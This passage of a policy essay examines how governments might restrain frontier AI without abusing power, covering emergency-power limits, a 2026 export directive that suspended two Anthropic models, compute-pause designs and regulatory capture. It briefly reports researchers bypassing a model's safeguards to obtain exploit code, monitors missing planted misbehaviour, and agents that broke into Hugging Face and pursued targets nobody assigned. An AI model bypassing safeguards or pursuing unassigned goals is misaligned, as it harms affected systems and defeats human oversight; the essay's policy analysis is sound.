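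A voluntary promise can sometimes become enforceable. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an online essay, says the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publicly joins a code of conduct and then breaks it, because that deceives the public. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, works this way and has brought more than 120 compliance actions. The essay argues that self-regulation is credible only with expert and independent assessment, consequences for companies that stay out, nearly complete membership, and regulators, insurers or courts to back it up. The accord has broad membership, but it only encourages companies to act, so it would be hard to prove that one had broken it. The threat of enforcement also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

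A state law, such as Illinois SB 315 on frontier AI developers, applies whether or not a company agrees to it. State officials can also use older laws. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control", and cited 80 incidents. A court can force a company to hand over documents it wouldn't show an evaluator. But lawsuits take years and usually begin after the harm, and a state has limited power over what a company does elsewhere.

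The European Union has the strongest formal powers over the models themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

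On paper, these powers cover all four steps in the chain. But the Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The Commission would also need specialists who could earn far more at the companies they were investigating. If it ordered an American company to withdraw its best model, European hospitals and banks would lose access to that model, which makes the threat harder to carry out.

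Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company and a regulator could agree in advance what will happen after a particular finding, so that nobody has to argue for a response during a crisis. For example, if evaluators found that a monitoring system missed more than a set share of planted misbehaviour, the company would have to stop using the model for AI research until it had repaired the monitoring system.

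### Two remaining stocks of smallpox

Governments have tried before to check those who hold something dangerous. After doctors eradicated smallpox, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by the mid-1980s only two official stocks remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is now at Vector, a Russian laboratory in Siberia. The World Health Organization inspects both laboratories, and an expert committee reviews any research that uses the live virus.

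Under this arrangement, outsiders have a short list of holders to check, and inspectors who know what to look for visit regularly. It has worked in the sense that neither official stock is known to have caused an outbreak since it began. But the WHO can't force either country to do anything. Its member states set a 1999 deadline for destroying the stocks and have put it off ever since. In January 2026 the United States, one of the two holders, formally withdrew from the WHO, which inspects its stock.

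The list also didn't reveal everything. According to people who worked in the programme, the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while it was one of the two official custodians. In 2014, staff clearing a government storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus. Canadian researchers later built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail, which suggests that a future holder might not need a stock. AI models are even easier to conceal, since a copy of the parameters fits on a few disks.

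### When the holder reviews itself

When US government agencies find a flaw in software, they use an internal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from intelligence agencies and civilian departments decide whether to tell the software maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. Telling the maker protects everyone who uses the program but gives up a useful means of attack. A company whose model has found thousands of flaws faces a similar choice.

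The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, according to former officials. It reportedly told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and the WannaCry attack used it in May. Within weeks of its publication, a tool held by a few had become a widespread threat, and the people it harmed had had no say in whether the NSA kept it.

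The government published the rules of the process later that year. They include civilian departments in the decisions, and officials are supposed to consider how badly the public would suffer if someone else found the flaw. But everyone who takes part works for the same government, and the NSA runs the secretariat. The rules also exempt some flaws that agencies obtained under agreements with sellers or foreign partners. In its first public count, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. It didn't say how many it had kept, so outsiders can't tell what share it disclosed.

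## Keeping governments' protective powers limited

A government with the power to switch off a dangerous AI model within hours can also use that power against a developer it dislikes. Emergency powers for wars and rebellions have posed the same problem for more than two thousand years. Constitutions have mostly addressed it by limiting how long these powers last and by letting someone other than whoever uses them decide when they start.

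In a crisis, the Roman Senate could advise one of the two consuls, the Republic's chief magistrates, to name a dictator. The dictator outranked every other official, usually had a single task such as winning a war, and had to step down within six months. By custom, the consul named someone else, so whoever declared the emergency did not gain the extra power. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an enemy army as dictator and returned to his farm after about two weeks.

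The arrangement worked for roughly three centuries. It failed once generals had armies more loyal to them than to the Republic. Sulla took Rome by force and became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. A six-month limit works only if someone can force the dictator to leave, and a ruler with a loyal AI workforce would be as hard to remove as Caesar was.

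### A majority that has to grow

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a modern version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government could act alone for about a week, until the legislature could vote. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent.

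In a legislature with 100 seats where everyone votes, a governing party with 55 seats would soon need help:

| Period | Votes needed to continue | Votes enough to end it | Opposition votes the governing party needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | None | No vote yet | None |
| To the end of month 2 | 51 | 50 | None |
| Months 3 and 4 | 60 | 41 | 5 |
| Months 5 and 6 | 70 | 31 | 15 |
| Each later two months | 80 | 21 | 25 |

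After six months the government needs the votes of 25 of the 45 opposition members. A real and continuing danger might persuade that many, but a pretext probably wouldn't. The power lapses unless enough opposition members keep voting for it, so nobody has to prove that the government is acting in bad faith. Ackerman would also give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what the government tells it when it votes.

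The schedule does not restrain a party that already holds 80 seats. It also lets 21 members end a power that the country still needs, or demand favours in return for keeping it. Ackerman accepts this risk because he thinks emergency powers are more likely to last too long than to end too early.

### Do the limits hold?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, doubt that any such schedule would survive a real crisis. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that only the executive has the secret information and the speed that an emergency requires. Legislators know less and fear being blamed if they refuse a power and an attack follows. Judges defer to officials for much the same reasons. If a law still forbids an action, officials can reinterpret it or find another law that allows the action. Posner and Vermeule think that elections and public opinion restrain a president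 far more than statutes do.

South Africa has tested part of Ackerman's idea. Its 1996 constitution, which he cites as a model, allows a state of emergency for 21 days. The National Assembly can extend it once by a simple majority, but each later extension needs 60 per cent. When Covid arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that lets a minister renew it every month. It lasted for about two years, and the rule requiring a growing majority never applied.

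American experience also supports the sceptics. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a notice. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but since a Supreme Court decision in 1983 the president has been able to veto the attempt. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. In a legislature of 100, ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes 67 votes, while under Ackerman's schedule 21 would eventually be enough.

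Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005, but Congress made 14 permanent and renewed the other two several times. In 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress used the next deadline to end that programme. The remaining provisions lapsed in 2020. France extended the state of emergency it declared after the 2015 Paris attacks six times, and ended it only once parliament had moved several of the powers into ordinary law.

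These cases are well known partly because the powers lasted, and many emergencies declared after floods or storms end unnoticed. But *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of those countries were presumably in trouble already, so the emergencies may not have caused all of the decline.

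Posner and Vermeule seem right that officials take the easiest legal route available, which is a reason to close the easy routes as well as to put a deadline on the official one. The American deadline of 2015 had an effect only because the public had learned how officials were using the power, so a sunset clause is much more useful if somebody has to publish a record of that use before the vote.

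### The order of 2 June

In June 2026, the US government adopted a voluntary and a compulsory measure on frontier AI within ten days. President Trump signed the voluntary measure, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, he had postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

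The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's terms, this part does not authorize compulsory licensing.

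A developer can refuse, which is the main protection against abuse. The order still has weaknesses. The 30 days come before approved defenders get the model, so a full review could use up a month of their head start. During that month the NSA, which finds software flaws for spying as well as defence, would have a flaw-finding model that most software makers lacked. Agencies must accept restrictions on how they use the models, but the order leaves these to a later framework. Officials who help choose the partners could also favour friendly companies. The order has no end date, so nobody has to show that the reviews are worth the delay.

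### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected defenders. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this included its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

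The department used export-control law, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. It can impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter, without first publishing a rule. It has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered foreigners everywhere.

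Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. One is a regulation on military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, although the department applied its letter to citizens of every country and didn't say what military use it meant to prevent. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

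It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it, because users of a closed model never receive its parameters and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can obtain much of the technology by training its own model on a large number of the closed model's answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

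### Two accounts of the danger

The letter gave no specific reason, so the public had to piece one together from what the two sides said. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. He described the directive as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic replied that the researchers had mostly asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the one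 attack, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the disagreement was largely about a fact that outsiders could have checked by giving the same code to the other models. A government that had to publish its evidence, or show it to an independent tester, would have had to answer this objection before taking a product away from the public. The critics at CEPA, a Washington research institute, add that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Reviewers can miss a bypass, but the fact that both governments had reviewed the model makes the lack of an explanation harder to excuse.

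### Appeal and withdrawal

Anthropic had few ways to challenge the directive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* lets a company harmed by one of the bureau's decisions ask its Under Secretary to reconsider. But Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the bureau, had signed the letter, so the Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have been judging his superior's decision. In July, Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

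Courts have less power than usual to check these decisions, because the export-control statute exempts them from the general law that lets people ask judges to review agency actions. A judge can probably still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted without any authority. Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company, brought a case on 23 June, but the department withdrew the directive a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

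Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 stayed unavailable. On 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

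By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused a larger number of harmless programming requests. It had promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, advance copies of its reports on attackers, and staff and computing power for joint research. Many of these promises may be good for safety, and Anthropic says some continued existing work. But it made them while officials could keep its best products off the market, so they are hard to call voluntary.

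### Comparing the two measures with the theory

| Limit | Order of 2 June | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | None | None |
| Somebody else must agree | The developer can refuse | Nobody |
| Public reasons | The order is public, but the tests are classified | None in the letter |
| Independent appeal | Little need, since taking part is voluntary | Reconsideration within the same department |
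| Equal treatment | All models above a hacking threshold | Two models from one company |

Under Ackerman's schedule, the directive would have needed 51 votes in the 100-seat legislature after its first week. Congress never voted on it. On 18 June, in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office asked Lutnick about his new use of the law, but a letter from Congress cannot end a directive.

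The episode also fits Posner and Vermeule's prediction about finding another law. The president had ruled out compulsory licensing only under his own order, and ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence under a different statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that companies now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. That overstates what one directive can establish, but other developers have reason to worry. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

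Export controls have grown in this way before. *Out of Control* traces the history of a rule on foreign goods made with American technology. Officials first extended it to restrict a few companies that looked like security threats, chiefly the Chinese firm Huawei. Few people objected, and the rule gradually came to cover hundreds of companies and much ordinary trade, without court review.

The directive ended within three weeks, which counts against the fear that such powers always last. Publicity, unhappy customers and the government's wish to keep the industry strong probably all helped end it. But none of these would protect a small company with few customers, or one whose models the public disliked.

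A better law would still let the government stop a dangerous release. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and fair statutory process. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits, proportionate remedies and judicial review, and keep the burden of proof on the government throughout. The essay also proposes separating the body that tests a model from the authority that acts on the results, much as in Rome the consul named a dictator but did not serve as one.

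Ackerman's periods are too long for this purpose. Closed models have recently been about four months ahead of open-weight ones, so a two-month suspension would use up half that lead. An official acting alone might instead be able to suspend a model for three days, and for two more weeks if an independent tester confirmed the danger. After that, a judge would have to approve each extension on stronger evidence than the last. For a directive like the one of 12 June, the tester would have had to report by 15 June on whether other models could do the same thing.

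### The "supply chain risk" designation

The directive looked more suspicious because Anthropic and the government were already in court. In February, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had named the company a "supply chain risk". Governments normally use this label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit to sabotage military systems. A company with this label can lose its military customers and the contractors that work for them.

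The dispute began over a contract. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. The department had a reasonable case that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to defend the country. But it could have acted on that principle by buying from another company. Calling a supplier a security threat because it refuses certain terms punishes it for refusing and discourages other companies from doing the same.

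The courts have issued conflicting rulings. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it was probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a second statute while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in mid-June, according to Rozenshtein, who calls it legally dubious.

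The California ruling came about a month after the announcement. That is fast for a court, and the ruling shows that judges can restrain a government that misuses a protective power. But a month is longer than the 18 days that the June export controls lasted. If officials can impose a new measure whenever a judge blocks the last one, a company can lose customers even if it wins in court. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of War, publicly celebrated the June directive. He didn't issue it, and his reaction doesn't prove the Commerce Department's motive, but an independent tester's report would have given people a better reason to trust the directive.

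### Three signatures a week

Officials can abuse a power more easily if they can aim it at one company. In *d/acc*, Buterin describes a way of pausing AI that would make such targeting very difficult. He would use it only if making people liable for the harm their AI systems cause seemed too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, while people prepare for a dangerous new kind of AI.

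Manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so if any of the bodies refused to sign, all the hardware would stop.

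Officials could not use the design to stop only Anthropic's models, or to keep their own army's machines running during a pause. They could much more easily fill a legal ban with exemptions. A machine has to receive the signatures but does not have to report where it is, who owns it or what it is doing. Buterin thinks people would resist extending the scheme to laptops because having to connect every week would be such a nuisance.

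Other abuses remain. All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them could stop the world's AI hardware, or threaten to do so unless it got something in return. Suppose that each body has a 2 per cent chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign, and a 70 per cent chance of refusing in a real emergency. If they decide independently, the number of signatures that the hardware needs makes a large difference:

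| Signatures needed to keep running | Wrongful pause in a year | Pause in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 97% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 78% |
| Any one | Under 0.001% | 34% |

Requiring all three makes a pause easy to start, which suits people who mainly fear a runaway AI. Requiring two would cut wrongful pauses by a factor of about fifty and still work in most emergencies. In practice the bodies would influence one another, and a powerful state might pressure all three.

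Buterin's permission to run expires every week, but a pause would have no end date. It would last until all three bodies signed again, so one body could prolong it for years by refusing to sign. Ackerman would make restrictions harder to continue over time. The same idea would work here if the chips needed three signatures during the first two months of a pause, two during the next two months and one after that. But a government eager to resume could then wait until it needed only one friendly body to sign.

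A pause would also increase the relative power of anyone with hidden hardware. If it stopped 96 per cent of the world's AI computing, and one state had secretly kept unlocked chips amounting to 2 per cent, that state's share would rise from 2 per cent to half of the computing still running. Random inspections might find such chips, but states rarely welcome inspectors at military sites. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap because he expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

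Small changes to the design could make it far more dangerous. If each chip needed its own signature, officials could withhold signatures from a newspaper, a political opponent or a foreign hospital. If chips had to report their location, a government could learn where a rival was building a data centre. If they also had to report what they were computing, the government could read trade secrets or identify dissidents. Manufacturers should therefore publish the design and let outsiders verify that the chip can't be used in any of these ways, even after an update.

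### The cost of waiting

All these limits assume that a government that forgoes a power now can still use it later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that this may be false for AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, but he makes the narrower claim that governments which don't want to restrain AI today should make sure they keep the ability to do so.

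He wants to keep open the option of banning training runs above a set amount of computing. States would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. He concentrates on training because it is much easier to control than the use of finished models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted.

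Several trends could make the plan unworkable. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places. Researchers are learning to train one model across many small, scattered groups of chips. Better methods also cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and inspectors can find any group of more than 100. Training would have to become 1,000 times more efficient before someone could do it undetected, which would take a little over six years at the slow rate and about 20 months at the fast one.

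Political changes may also end the chance to stop AI development. Stopping will be expensive once the economy depends on ever better AI, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. Barnett rates some of these changes as reversible, such as states' refusal to accept inspections, and others as almost impossible to reverse, such as better training methods or the release of a dangerous model. No one can tell in advance where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early.

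This argument is strong for some powers and weak for others. Entrenchment is also hard to reverse, and Barnett points out that the equipment for slowing or steering AI is largely the same as the equipment for halting it. An abusive government could also use this equipment, including the chips he calls for that stop working unless they securely report their location. Those chips would help inspectors find smuggled hardware, but they lack the protections of Buterin's shared signatures. Barnett also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and having them rent computing from large cloud companies, which would benefit from the change.

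Governments could instead act early where delay does lasting damage and the scope for abuse is small. A register of large chip sales would show where the big data centres are, but not what anyone asks a model. Governments could also confine the machines that make advanced chips to a few countries without watching any users. Researchers can study how to verify a training ban long before anyone adopts one. The powers to order a shutdown or inspect what a customer is computing could take effect only after a vote, and expire unless a second vote renewed them.

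A lasting ban on large training runs would still fit badly with Ackerman's schedule. After six months, 21 of 100 legislators could end it, so a rival country would have little reason to rely on the ban and stop its own training. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. Both countries had negotiated and ratified those treaties in the ordinary way. An emergency power could halt training for the first few months, while legislators debated whether to replace it with a treaty with its own inspectors, courts and review date.

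## How safety rules can protect a monopoly, and how to prevent it

Limits on officials don't stop companies from profiting from the rules those officials make. A safety programme can strengthen a firm that already leads its market, even if everyone involved acts honestly. The firm then has a reason to defend the programme after the danger has passed, and more money to do so.

Safety measures can entrench leading firms in four main ways. A rule may cost every firm the same amount, which hurts small firms most. Firms given early access to a restricted model can use it to improve their products. Leading firms may write the standards that their rivals have to meet. And customers may find it hard to leave the company that protects them.

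### The same bill for every firm

Suppose, for illustration, that every AI developer has to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits, security and lawyers:

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $100 million | 20% |

The cost would barely affect the largest firm but might force the smallest to close. The largest could even gain if losing a competitor is worth more to it than $20 million. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market.

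An American toy safety law, for example, protected children from lead but also favoured Mattel over small toymakers for a few years. Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, many because of lead paint, and Congress responded by making manufacturers pay independent laboratories to test children's products. Regulators then let Mattel use its own laboratories, while people who made wooden toys at home had to pay outside ones. Congress eased the rules for the smallest makers in 2011.

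The effect doesn't always last. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the European Union's data-protection law in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Just after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for these suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated. The number of suppliers per website had recovered by the end of that year.

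Legislators can exempt small firms by setting a threshold. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic proposed in June that testing should be compulsory only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer has AI revenue above $500 million or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Under this rule, the firm in the example with $100 million in revenue would normally pay nothing.

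A threshold leaves other problems. A firm whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would spend the whole increase on compliance, so its owners might prefer to sell it to a larger competitor. A laboratory with a $900 million research budget but no sales would be exempt, even if it trained a dangerous model and published the parameters. The limit on computing also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in about two years.

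A levy on revenue would avoid some of this. The three firms in the table need $60 million of tests between them, which a levy of about 0.12 per cent would cover. The largest firm would contribute about $59 million and the smallest about $120,000. Every dangerous model would face the same test, however little its developer earned. The largest firm could fairly complain that it was paying for its competitors' tests, though the levy would take only a small share of its revenue.

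### A head start in the market

Some of the companies in Project Glasswing sell security products, so a model that helps them protect the public also helps them win customers. Suppose that two equally good security firms each win half of all contracts, which last three years. One firm gets a restricted model six months before the other and wins 80 per cent of the contracts that come up during that time. A sixth of all contracts come up in six months, so its share of the market grows by:

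(0.8 − 0.5) × 1/6 = 5 percentage points

A company that gets a model before its rival can keep the customers it wins for up to three years, long after the rival has the same model. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April analysis in ProMarket, which covers competition policy, arguing that Glasswing may break American antitrust law. Anthropic has a good safety reason to keep the list of companies with access short, but that reason doesn't justify admitting one of two equally secure competitors before the other.

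### Standards that suit their authors

AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can pass. The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both offered Washington drafts. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). A bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought it would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

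The companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and officials who refused all such help would go without that knowledge. A government that employed its own specialists could accept a company's draft and still recognise the clauses that mainly protect the company.

### Tied to the seller of the defence

A hospital that relies on one company's AI to watch its network will gradually build its procedures around that AI. Suppose a rival product costs $100,000 a year and switching to it costs $300,000. Changing suppliers would then cost the hospital $600,000 over three years, so its current supplier can charge almost $200,000 a year without losing the customer.

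Subsidies such as OpenAI's $1 billion for defenders make it easier to get into this position. The hospital also can't go without protection while it looks for something cheaper. It needs more protection as attackers get better models. The firms selling that protection are often those whose research improves everyone's models, so they can profit from this growing need even if nobody intends it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

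These worries became a public dispute on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

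He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what his critics accuse him of wanting.

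By 30 November he was asking for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, the law would cover only frontier companies and would have five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
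2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
5. Regulators could stop models that passed set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

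Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

Hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an AI system that shares human values could slip out of control if its intelligence exceeded people's by too much. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes their two principles. The first is that AI should exceed human intelligence only up to a limit, which could be raised as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new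 level of ability.

The two plans differ most in who would decide:

| Question | Amodei's law | Altman and Brockman's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | A qualified agency | The developers, by agreement |
| Who checks them? | Public agencies or licensed testers | They name nobody |
| What happens to a company that ignores them? | Regulators can block its model | They name no penalty |
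| Where is the first limit? | No figure | No figure |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI gave governments no specific role. But Altman and Brockman said common standards should apply to every developer and allow different technical methods.

Their preferred measure shows how hard that is. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. If a model gives a whole text the probability *p*, and the text has *N* tokens, its perplexity is:

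(1/*p*)^(1/*N*)

Suppose two models each give the same text a probability of 1 in 4,096. If the first divides the text into 6 tokens and the second into 12, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although the second predicted the text no better. Calculating perplexity per letter instead of per token would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training.

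Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company that specialised in those techniques could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity while a competitor with similarly capable models had to stop. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders can't check. Perplexity could still be a useful measure if an independent laboratory calculated it for every company's models.

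### Motive and effect

In August, David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that people who see all regulation as regulatory capture oversimplify as much as those who see it only as a restraint on corporations. He said the effect depends on what the regulation consists of. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that in September Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly using safety as a pretext to build a cartel.

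Amodei had financial reasons to want a reputation for safety. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and his second essay appeared 11 days later. Tech Trenches' critical essay *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company had already told investors about the training delay in October, and argues that no outsider can verify the dates. METR's staff inside Anthropic could presumably verify them.

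But some proposals in Dario Amodei's second essay would be inconvenient for Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted to make things easy for itself would probably have asked for the opposite.

In deciding on a rule, what it does matters much more than what Amodei wants, which nobody can settle. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. That objection would apply even if Amodei were entirely sincere, and the public may need a rule even if the company supporting it is selfish.

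The design of a slowdown affects the gap between companies, but the two designs described here both leave the same company ahead. Suppose that company A is 120 days ahead of company B. If every developer has to wait 75 days on reaching a certain ability, B cuts the lead to 45 days while A waits, but the lead returns to 120 days once B has reached the same point and waited too. If both companies instead stop on the same date, the lead doesn't change.

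The effect would be different if the waiting period ended when a company proved its safeguards, because a smaller company with better safeguards could then overtake a larger one. Amodei's fifth principle could work like this, but only if the tests were hard to fake. Mowshowitz worries that a company such as Meta or xAI could produce an acceptable risk report without taking it seriously. A rule that companies could satisfy that way would still cost every firm money while protecting nobody.

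The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies. This objection is weaker against a law that exempts small developers, though it could still apply to a firm just above the threshold. Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their ban would prevent the leading companies from selling the most valuable product they hope to offer.

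### The antitrust exemption

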